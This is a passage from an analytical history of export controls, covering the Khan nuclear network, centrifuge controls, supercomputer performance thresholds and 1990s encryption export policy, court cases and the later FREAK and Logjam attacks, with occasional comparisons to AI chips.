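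Iran and North Korea were customers of the network before Libya. North Korea gave Pakistan missile technology in exchange, according to an expert quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*. Libya placed the largest order. The network agreed to make the centrifuge parts, assemble the machines and run them at a site outside Tripoli, and it also supplied a weapon design.

American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. They had penetrated the network thoroughly enough to follow parts from the factory, which allowed the interception of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, in 2003. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* reports that the ship's containers held thousands of centrifuge components from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the suppliers' group. Libya gave up its weapons programme that year. Khan confessed in 2004 but later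 retracted, and Pakistan released him from house arrest in 2009. Of the roughly 40 people publicly identified as his associates, only a few were in prison in 2007.

David Albright, a former weapons inspector, called the affair a massive failure of multilateral export controls, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. His judgment is hard to dispute as it applies to licensing, which missed the trade for years before intelligence agencies stopped the shipment. The UN Security Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which for the first time required every state to adopt export controls. But three years later, Fitzpatrick found that many countries still had no export control laws and only a handful investigated violations thoroughly.

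It is less clear whether the network sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Fitzpatrick thinks it greatly lowered the technical barriers, and that Libya might have had a bomb by 2007 if it had not given up its programme. Montgomery argues that the network slowed its customers down. They received a difficult design, faulty parts and incomplete instructions. They also all used the same parts, so discovering one programme exposed the others. North Korea did learn to make the centrifuges itself, probably by 2009, but its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium. Montgomery's argument is strongest for Libya, which got very little for its money. It is weaker for Iran, which might not have got as far without Khan's help.

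### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the State Department, thinks the controls would have failed even without smugglers. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls can restrict. The technology needed for such a centrifuge has not changed, while ordinary manufacturing has improved.

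Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concluded that technology was a real barrier at first but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 states in the study built enrichment facilities without outside help. Secret studies by the American and British governments had supported the same view. Kemp adds that a clandestine centrifuge plant is very hard to find, so inspectors cannot be counted on to catch what export controls miss. He wants governments to work mainly on reducing the threats and the expected prestige that lead states to seek the bomb.

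The history also contains evidence against the strongest reading of this argument. Several of the successful countries, such as Sweden and Italy, had advanced industries, so their success is weak evidence of what a poorer state could do. Kemp makes an exception for Libya and possibly Iraq, whose governments could not run a research programme well, and he accepts that technology barriers make such weaknesses worse. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, stresses that Kemp does not want to abolish controls. They can still force a state to solve problems that it would rather pay others to solve, and keep it from building the best machines.

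Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's centrifuge design took six years to complete, against an average of two for simpler home-grown programmes. Some of that gap must reflect differences between the countries, but it suggests that controls are much better at slowing states that depend on imports than states that don't. Most of the states that could manage without imports have not wanted a bomb.

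### Why so few states have the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and far more could build them. Export controls cannot explain why a country that already has the technology holds back. Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. Montgomery attributes the end of early weapons research in Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany largely to a lack of motive. Kemp points to the economic and security ties with the United States that many such countries would have put at risk. Alliances and a lack of demand were probably the main reasons these countries held back.

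The NPT made their restraint a legal commitment and let neighbours check on one another. Jenkins counts only nine members known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear activities after joining, and says all but Iraq and Syria gave them up well short of a weapon. That count slightly overstates the treaty's success, since North Korea was a member before it left and tested a bomb. Inspections also missed most of Iraq's programme before 1991. Still, nearly every state has joined the treaty, so a secret programme is a breach of a promise and gives other governments grounds to act when they find one.

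Export controls mattered more where a government wanted the bomb but lacked the industry to make it. Pakistan lost time, and Libya had to buy from a network that foreign intelligence services were watching. Controls also helped expose weapons programs, because states revealed what they were doing when they had to search abroad for parts. But controls could not remove Pakistan's fear of India, which American officials in 1978 considered "undiminished" by the loss of the French plant.

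The suppliers' rules also differed from CoCom's by rewarding compliance: a country that accepted inspections could buy reactors and fuel. Gallagher and colleagues judge that such cooperative arrangements were weaker than some governments wanted but more stable and successful than the Cold War denial of conventional technology. Because nuclear denial was always combined with incentives, the nuclear record is poor evidence that denial works alone.

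### Why fissile material is easier to control than most things

Fissile material has physical properties that make it easier to control, and most dual-use goods, including AI chips, share only some of them. Uranium ore is fairly common, but weapon-grade uranium and separated plutonium are scarce because making them requires a costly industrial process. Inspectors can also measure how much material enters and leaves a plant and ask about any difference.

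Uranium also leaves traces that a state has trouble removing completely. When North Korea gave American officials samples of aluminium tubes, the samples had highly enriched uranium on them. Detection still has limits, since a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide and well-shielded uranium gives off little radiation that a distant instrument could detect.

Running a reactor or detonating a bomb uses up fissile material, so a state that wants more must keep producing or buying it. Each purchase gives other governments another chance to intervene. Stored weapons are an exception, because their uranium or plutonium lasts for many years.

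Khan's network put centrifuge designs on computer disks, which its customers could copy as often as they liked. To produce enriched uranium, they still had to build the centrifuges and obtain uranium to run through them.

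## Supercomputers and limits that technical progress overtook, 1990–2006

The basic gas centrifuge changed little after the 1960s, so the nuclear suppliers could leave it on their lists for decades. Computers changed much faster, and within ten years an ordinary office could buy a machine as powerful as one a weapons laboratory had used. So American officials controlled computers above a certain speed and raised the limit as commercial machines reached it.

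Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed the Commerce Department's approval. In January 1985 the department first exempted some personal computers, such as IBM's PC-XT, because it could not track millions of small machines that companies made and sold worldwide. It kept its controls on supercomputers. The United States and Japan, the main producers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their supercomputer exports, at first using a list of about ten named models. New products soon made such lists out of date, so in 1991 the two governments switched to a performance threshold.

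### How the threshold worked

The threshold was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A computer's MTOPS rating is roughly how many million operations its processors could carry out each second if they never had to wait for data, adjusted, as in the later measure for AI chips, for the length of the numbers they handle. CoCom had adopted the formula in 1990 so that officials could compare machines of very different designs. The formula depended only on the hardware, so nobody had to test how well a computer ran a particular program.

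From January 1996 the limit also depended on where the buyer was. The Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences.
- Tier 2, which included Latin America and much of South-East Asia, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers above 7,000.
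- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Its figures come from two reports for Congress, the General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (2000) and McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). From 1999 on, the dates are when the limits were announced.

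| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | The Commerce Department publishes its definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Washington had wanted 2,000, but Japan objected |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | The four tiers begin |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The limit for military buyers rises to 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Romania moves from tier 3 to tier 2 |
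| August 2000 | 28,000 | The separate military limit ends |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tiers 1 and 2 merge |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Latvia moves from tier 3 to tier 1 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, which is a doubling about once a year.

The lower limit for military buyers worked only if exporters knew who their customers were. After the US government refused several applications to sell computers for nuclear work in Russia, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov reportedly got 16 IBM machines without a licence. Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town after two years of negotiation. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, which returned it that November.

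In the same month Congress passed a law that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If one of four departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. American officials also had to check each machine after delivery. By January 2002 they had about 700 inspections outstanding, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

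### When a threshold is worth having

The Commerce and Defense Departments had paid for a study of where to set the 1996 limit, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). The study argued that a threshold made sense only if some important military problems required a very fast computer, a hostile country had the scientists and industry to use the results, and governments could control the computers in practice.

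The third condition gives a lower limit, because a threshold is pointless if it is below the speed of the best machine that a hostile country can build or can buy without anyone being able to track it. Goodman and his co-authors listed what makes a computer hard to track: it is small and fairly cheap, dealers sell it, thousands are in use, a second-hand market exists, and the owner can add processors without the maker's help. They judged that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after going on sale. This gave officials some warning, because the products that would set the lower limit in 1997 were already on the market in 1995.

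Military needs set the upper limit for the control threshold. For each use, the researchers asked the people doing the work what the smallest adequate computer was, and looked up its MTOPS rating. A threshold above that rating leaves uncontrolled a machine that can do the job. If ordinary computers are already fast enough for every important military use, no threshold is worth having.

In mid-1995 the study put the lower limit at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses began at about 7,000, including developing underwater sound sensors and processing radar images. Another began at about 10,000, including military weather forecasting. This left a narrow usable range, and Goodman and colleagues expected the lower limit to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997.

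The government set its civilian limit at 7,000, just below the first group of uses. Its limit of 2,000 for military buyers was well below the speed of machines that the study considered uncontrollable. A licence requirement at that level could alert officials to a suspicious sale, but it could not stop a determined buyer from getting such a computer.

The study also found that most military work did not need a supercomputer. Many of the roughly 600 research, design and testing applications it examined required less than 1,000 MTOPS. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray computer rated at 958 MTOPS. By then, even a basic nuclear weapon could be designed on computers whose export could not be effectively controlled.

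These estimates of military need were less reliable than those of what was on the market, because the researchers had about three months and relied on American practice. Scientists in a country with poor hardware might write more efficient programs and manage with a slower machine, which would lower the upper limit and narrow the range further.

### How ordinary computers caught up

American companies' own products put the most pressure on the threshold. In 1988, Silicon Graphics put several processors in one workstation, a powerful desktop computer for engineers. Other makers followed from 1992, and within three years the performance of such machines grew about a hundredfold. Goodman and colleagues found that these workstations had overtaken most, if not all, of the supercomputers that Russia, China and India had built.

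Those national projects show that the earlier controls had both limited other countries and encouraged them to build their own machines. China could neither import the supercomputers it needed nor make competitive ones. India's weather bureau received a Cray in 1986, but under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Partly because of such conditions and partly because of the price, Indian engineers began building their own machines from commercial Western processors linked together. They introduced the Param 8600 in 1992, and within a few years there were more than 30 Param systems in India and abroad, including in Canada and Germany. India had become a minor supplier but still depended on Western chips.

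By the end of the decade a single desktop computer could come close to the official limits, and Apple used this in a 1999 commercial for its Power Mac G4. James Lewis, in an opinion piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank, recalls that it showed tanks surrounding a "dangerous" Mac. But the tier system covered dual-use goods, so being subject to it did not make a computer a weapon. The fastest mass-market processor was still below 4,000 MTOPS in August 2000, so a single-processor desktop in 1999 could not have reached the 7,000 limit for civilian buyers in China or Russia. If the Mac exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, Apple would have needed a licence to sell it to a military buyer in either country and would have had to notify the Commerce Department of a civilian sale. It could have sold the computer in Western Europe or Japan without a licence.

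Similar stories appeared in 2000 about Sony's PlayStation 2, after Japan's trade ministry put the console under Japanese export controls because its processor might help to guide a missile. The controls required permission for some shipments but did not ban exports, and Sony began selling the console in America and Europe later that year.

### How long a threshold lasts

How long a threshold lasts depends on how far it is above the speed of uncontrolled machines and how quickly those machines improve. If their speed doubles every 18 months, a threshold that starts at *k* times their speed lasts 1.5 × log₂*k* years. A threshold at ten times their speed lasts about five years, because a tenfold increase takes a little more than three doublings. One at three times their speed lasts just under two and a half years.

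Doubling the threshold therefore adds only 18 months, however high it already is. In 1995 the first important group of military uses began at about 1.7 times the lower limit. A threshold set there would have lasted about 13 months, close to the study's own forecast. A limit that lasted five years would have left most of what officials wanted to protect uncontrolled.

The margins became even smaller. In August 2000 the government set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because it expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available early in 2001. At the same rate of progress, computers would pass the new limit about two months after that machine became common. Congress made the problem worse by requiring a six-month wait before any increase in the notification level took effect. To last six months, a limit had to be about 26 per cent above the rating of widely available computers,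 and this one was only 8 per cent above. The government raised it to 85,000 in January 2001. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a licence for Russia or China under the 1996 rules.

This problem was foreseeable. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. Goodman and his co-authors wanted them reviewed at least once a year.

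### Clusters

A buyer could also get around the threshold by legally importing several computers that each fell below it and linking them into a cluster. The network equipment was on general sale, and software for dividing the work among the machines was free on the internet. GAO reported in 2000 that engineers had built clusters of readily available parts rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. One Indian computing centre already on the Entity List advertised such a system.

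The rating exaggerated what some clusters could do. According to Goodman and colleagues, data moved between the machines 10 to 100 times more slowly than inside a tightly built supercomputer. This hardly mattered for work that divides into independent pieces, such as analysing many images, but clusters did much worse at weather prediction, where the processors must keep exchanging results. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that running a cluster was harder than building one. For this reason, the 1995 study had used multiprocessor workstations rather than clusters to set its lower limit.

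The auditors still called the control "ineffective" because it could not stop countries from assembling more computing power than the limit allowed. They also found MTOPS unreliable for single machines, since it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory. A machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. But the clusters' weaknesses suggest that in 2000 the threshold still made some tightly connected calculations harder, even though it no longer limited the total computing power a country could assemble.

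### The missing security studies and the new formula

The 1997 law required the president to justify each increase in the limit by reporting on the foreign availability of such computers, all their potential military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered 22 military applications, although an earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. Of the 172, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase was about to decontrol. The report did not assess the security effect of any of them. It said that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries were unlikely to use such computers effectively for military work. But when the security agencies were asked for the earlier study which countries could do so, they gave few answers.

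Concentrating on availability made some sense, because evidence that an uncontrollable computer is militarily useful doesn't make it controllable. But without a study of military needs, nobody could tell whether any limit above the performance of widely available computers was still worth having. The Pentagon also needed to know what rivals could now do so that it could prepare, and the auditors recommended that it work out countermeasures. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department replied that officials were already studying such questions, but gave the auditors no documents showing this. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again found that the justification had focused on availability.

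By then many officials doubted that the controls were worth keeping. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending them, but the 1997 law prevented it. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none. The burden on exporters had also become fairly small. McLoughlin and Fergusson put licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China at $35 million in 2004, compared with total American computer exports of $24 billion.

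The government eventually changed the formula. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, agreed on a new one, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). It measures, in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second), how fast a computer can add and multiply numbers of at least 64 bits, arithmetic common in scientific simulation. The new formula still measured peak hardware speed, so it did not stop buyers from linking machines below the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the new limit, like those before it, did not fully address what Congress had required.

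## Encryption software, 1976–2000

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key (a secret number) can read it. Unlike a computer, which had to be carried across a border, the software could be sent abroad over a telephone line, and recipients could copy it. The US government nevertheless classed such programs as munitions until 1996 and kept strict limits on their export until January 2000.

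### Why a program counted as a munition

After the Second World War almost all the buyers of encryption equipment were governments, so the State Department put the whole field on its munitions list, whatever a product's strength or purpose. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, say that it stayed there long after most observers had stopped considering this reasonable. They were not neutral, since both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with a large export business, and Whitfield Diffie had helped to invent modern civilian cryptography.

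The encryption controls also differed from those on machine tools or centrifuges in their aim, which was to let the US government keep reading other countries' messages. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher quotes a State Department official who said the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep vital information from the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the department on what to control.

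Classifying encryption software as a munition slowed ordinary sales abroad. Every export needed its own licence naming the final customer, and a software company that sold through dealers often didn't know who that was. Approval could take weeks or months. Officials who license dual-use goods are supposed to consider whether the buyer could get the same thing from a foreign supplier, but the munitions law allowed a sale to be refused even if the buyer could.

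At first officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. This worked badly, because a system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department reached a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used one of two algorithms from the company could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

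### What 40 bits meant

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Forty bits give about 1.1 trillion keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its sensitive but unclassified data, used 56 bits, which give about 72,000 trillion keys, or 65,536 times as many. If the algorithm has no flaw, an attacker has to try the keys one after another and finds the right one halfway through on average. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in a month would need almost 5,500 years to try every 56-bit key.

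Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the attacker's work but adds almost no work for the user. If computers double in speed every 18 months, 16 extra bits keep a message safe for another 24 years. At that rate, a maximum key length set by regulation loses the equivalent of one bit of security every 18 months.

Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. That was too little protection for a company's product plans, but more than the NSA wanted. Interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to test whether a message is worth recording, so even weak encryption would have seriously obstructed the agency if a few per cent of the world's traffic had used it.

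Between 1995 and 1998, researchers and volunteers publicly broke keys of both lengths, mostly in contests that RSA Data Security had set up to show how weak the keys were.

| Date | Key length | Who broke it | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a French researcher | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley | About 250 workstations | 3½ hours |
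| June 1997 | 56 bits | DESCHALL, a volunteer project | Tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet | About 3 months |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | distributed.net, another volunteer project | Tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet | About 40 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |

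The estimate of one month on one 1992 computer looks too short, at least for the cipher Doligez attacked, since his workstations alone used about 960 machine-days. By 1998 the difference hardly mattered, because the foundation's machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

### How encryption spread anyway

Strong encryption first became available outside government through academic publication. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then both at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a line others can overhear. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by the Stanford researchers could break export law. The talk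 went ahead after consultation with the university's lawyers. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by a University of Wisconsin professor.

The NSA hoped for legal power over cryptographic research like the power the government claimed over nuclear research. A committee of the American Council on Education proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion. After that, the government concentrated on products, where export law gave it power over any company that sold abroad.

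Export controls had less power over a programmer who wasn't selling anything. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the rules allowed for export. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, but prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

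Diffie and Landau suspect that the government decided not to prosecute Zimmermann partly because MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The book used a typeface that scanners could easily read, so a buyer in another country could turn it back into a working program. The government did not challenge the publication, and it would have been awkward to prosecute Zimmermann for putting code on a network when a university press was selling it in bookshops. No official has confirmed that this was the reason.

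Foreign companies were also selling encryption during this period. According to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005), CoCom decided in 1991 to let its members export mass-market encryption software, and most of them followed that decision, while the United States kept separate rules. The American company Trusted Information Systems began a survey of foreign encryption products in 1993, and by December 1997 it had listed 656 from 29 countries. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the survey in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999) and found 805 products from 35 countries. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES.

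An industry group that campaigned against the controls paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of its five authors worked for a company that sold encryption software. The researchers found most of the new products by searching the web, so some of the growth may reflect better searching. The counts also don't measure sales. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than labeled. But it also found that customers couldn't judge a product's real strength and sometimes chose the foreign one because it looked stronger.

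Some foreign firms did gain from the difference in rules. Brokat, a German company, began by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the American controls had helped it enter a much larger business than encryption.

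### Escrow, recovery and a change of department

The Clinton administration looked for a way to permit strong encryption without losing the ability to read it. In 1993 it proposed a replacement for DES, usually called Clipper, with 80-bit keys and built-in government access. Under this system, known as key escrow, the government would split a copy of each device's key and deposit the parts with federal agencies. Investigators with legal authority could combine the parts and decrypt what the device had sent.

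The U.S. government adopted Clipper as a standard in February 1994, but few others wanted it. Foreign customers had good reason to avoid a product whose keys the U.S. government held. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access while still using the strong cipher, which made the scheme much less useful even against people who bought it.

The administration next tried using export licences. In autumn 1996 it offered companies a two-year window to export 56-bit DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let someone other than the user retrieve a lost or withheld key. Officials avoided the word "escrow" because it had acquired a bad reputation. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that many businesses wanted a way to recover lost or corrupted keys, but wanted the market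 to develop it and objected to a government role. The policy also hurt products that had no recovery feature. An advisory panel to the Commerce Department found in 1998 that foreign governments and rival firms were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door.

In September 1998 the administration dropped the condition for exporting 56-bit products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours two months earlier, and customers around the world already expected 128-bit keys.

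At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, formally placing encryption alongside other dual-use technologies. But some of the same officials moved with it, the Justice Department joined the export reviews, and the new regulations denied encryption software the usual exceptions for published material, fundamental research and items already available abroad.

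### Three lawsuits over code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and the government had conceded that it wouldn't stop anyone from exporting a printed book. Three Americans went to court over whether the government could control the same text in electronic form.

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said that he could export the book freely, but it classified a diskette containing the same code as a "defense article". In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) upheld the decision. He was willing to assume that the code was speech, but he found that the government was controlling what the code could do and was not trying to suppress the ideas in it. He also thought it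 rational to treat the diskette differently, since Karn admitted that the code in the book took more time and effort to use. Karn argued that the ciphers were already available abroad, but Richey said that courts should not second-guess the president on such matters.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper describing how it worked. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the code, the paper and a set of instructions in plain English. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. A district judge in San Francisco ruled for him three times in 1996 and 1997, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one.

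Fletcher's majority opinion treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts accept such rules only with clear standards and quick review. Here officials could refuse whenever an export was not "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", they had no deadline once they referred a case to the president, and no court could review the result. The government argued that code is a working part of a machine. Fletcher answered that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that Bernstein's code was "text intended for human understanding" (quoted in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*). That reasoning applies less well to published AI model weights, the closest modern parallel,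 because nobody can read them as text.

The ruling lasted less than five months. Chief Judge Hug withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Before that panel met, the government loosened its rules on published source code, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court in April 2000 (Brausch, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2016). Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. The district court ended the case in 2003 without deciding whether they were constitutional, because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

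Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. He lost in the district court, which thought code too functional to count as protected speech. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* and held that code was protected. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He added that national security could outweigh the right to publish code, but he didn't decide whether it did in this case, which he sent back to be reconsidered under the new rules.

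None of the three cases reached the Supreme Court, so no ruling bound the whole country. The government's changes to its rules were a major reason. Karn's appeal was pending when encryption moved to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court returned his case for reconsideration without reversing or vacating Richey's decision, according to a filing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The January 2000 rule then interrupted the other two cases. The Sixth Circuit's holding that source code is protected speech survived, but neither case produced a binding decision on whether requiring a licence to export it is constitutional.

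### Why Washington gave way

Vice-President Al Gore announced the change on 16 September 1999, and the new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. Key length largely stopped determining whether a product could be exported. A company could export a "retail" product, one sold widely, in large volumes and without much customisation or support, after a single government review, and could ship it if it heard nothing for thirty days. Anyone could post open-source code on the web after notifying the government. Sales to foreign governments remained under tighter control, as did products meant to protect communications networks. In July 2000 the United States dropped the licence requirement for exports to the European Union and several other countries, a month after the EU had freed its own encryption trade with much the same group.

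The growth of online shopping and banking seems to have contributed more to the retreat than leakage did, because it gave American companies sales to lose and made weak encryption a problem for ordinary customers. PGP had been abroad since 1991 and foreign companies were selling hundreds of encryption products by 1997, yet the controls stayed. Diffie and Landau also stress open-source software, which programmers in many countries wrote together. The controls were designed for finished products with one responsible manufacturer, but a foreign programmer could add encryption to an open-source system that had left the United States without any.

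Companies took their complaints to Congress. A House bill to free most encryption exports passed five committees in 1999 and was heading for a vote when the administration announced its own, similar change. Clinton had threatened a veto, and earlier versions had lacked the votes to override one, so the bill might not have become law. If it had, officials would have lost the freedom to tighten the rules later, which the administration's regulation let them keep. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records no further action on the bills.

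The Clinton administration also failed to get its allies to keep the same controls. In 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar members to exempt mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits, but each country could apply this rule as it chose. Soon afterwards a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, and many Europeans concluded that they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from the United States.

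Resistance within the government had weakened. Officials had publicly defended the controls by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, because they could not openly say that they were spying on friendly countries. This pushed their proposals towards court-ordered access for the police. Such access was of little use to agencies that wanted to sift foreign traffic in bulk, so those agencies lost some of their enthusiasm. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and companies would not build strong encryption into it if they couldn't export the result. Gore, who was running for president, also needed support in Silicon Valley.

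The lawsuits probably influenced the form of the new rule more than the decision to loosen the limits. Officials had already loosened them in 1996 and 1998, before any appeals court ruled against them. But the special treatment of published source code addressed the plaintiffs' main complaint, and it came when the Ninth Circuit was about to rehear Bernstein's case. The timing of the wider change fits the pressure from Congress better than it fits the lawsuits. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor his colleagues joined him, and he soon dropped the idea.

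### What the controls delayed

American law never restricted the encryption that people could use inside the United States, but export controls had much the same effect. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, because the two had to work together, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Netscape made a 128-bit browser for Americans, but getting it was enough trouble that most of them ended up with the 40-bit international edition.

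Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, judge that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Measured by delay, the controls worked better than the leaks suggest. Anyone determined to have strong encryption in 1995 could download PGP, but most people used whatever came with their software, which helped any agency that wanted to read large amounts of foreign traffic. The study by the Commerce Department and the NSA supports this view, since it found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software.

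The length of the delay is harder to establish. When the controls were relaxed, encryption still protected only a tiny share of the world's communications. Diffie and Landau attribute this partly to the difficulty of building it into networks and to the high initial cost. The value of what the NSA could read in the meantime is secret.

The government kept some controls on encryption even after it relaxed the rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a policy that still required review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". Officials have simplified these requirements several times since. But the State Department still licenses encryption designed for military use, some commercial products still need a government review before export,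 and anyone who publishes source code with non-standard cryptography must notify BIS.

### The weak modes that stayed behind

In the 1990s Netscape built "export" modes into SSL, the system that protects connections between browsers and websites, so that its weaker international browser could talk to any server. These modes used 40-bit keys for the messages and 512-bit public keys to set up the connection. An attacker can break a public key by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every value, so it has to be much longer than an ordinary key to give the same protection. Diffie and Landau rated a 650-bit public key as equal in strength to an ordinary 64-bit key. Nobody needed the export modes after 2000, but many servers continued to accept them, often because no one had turned them off.

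In March 2015 researchers in France and the United States disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request an export-strength key. The server sent a 512-bit key, and a bug made many browsers accept it even though they had requested a stronger one. The attacker then had to factor a 512-bit number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to give it. This had taken an international team months in 1999, but by 2015 it took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so one calculation could expose many connections. When the attack was disclosed, more than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted, including the NSA's, were vulnerable to it.

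That May, an overlapping group of researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys, which Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself rather than a bug in the browser. Most of the vulnerable servers shared a few 512-bit prime numbers, and after about a week of computation on one prime, an attacker could break each new connection that used it in around a minute. Among the million most popular websites, about 8 per cent of those offering secure connections were vulnerable. Browser makers responded by refusing such short keys, which companies had last needed for an export licence fifteen years earlier.

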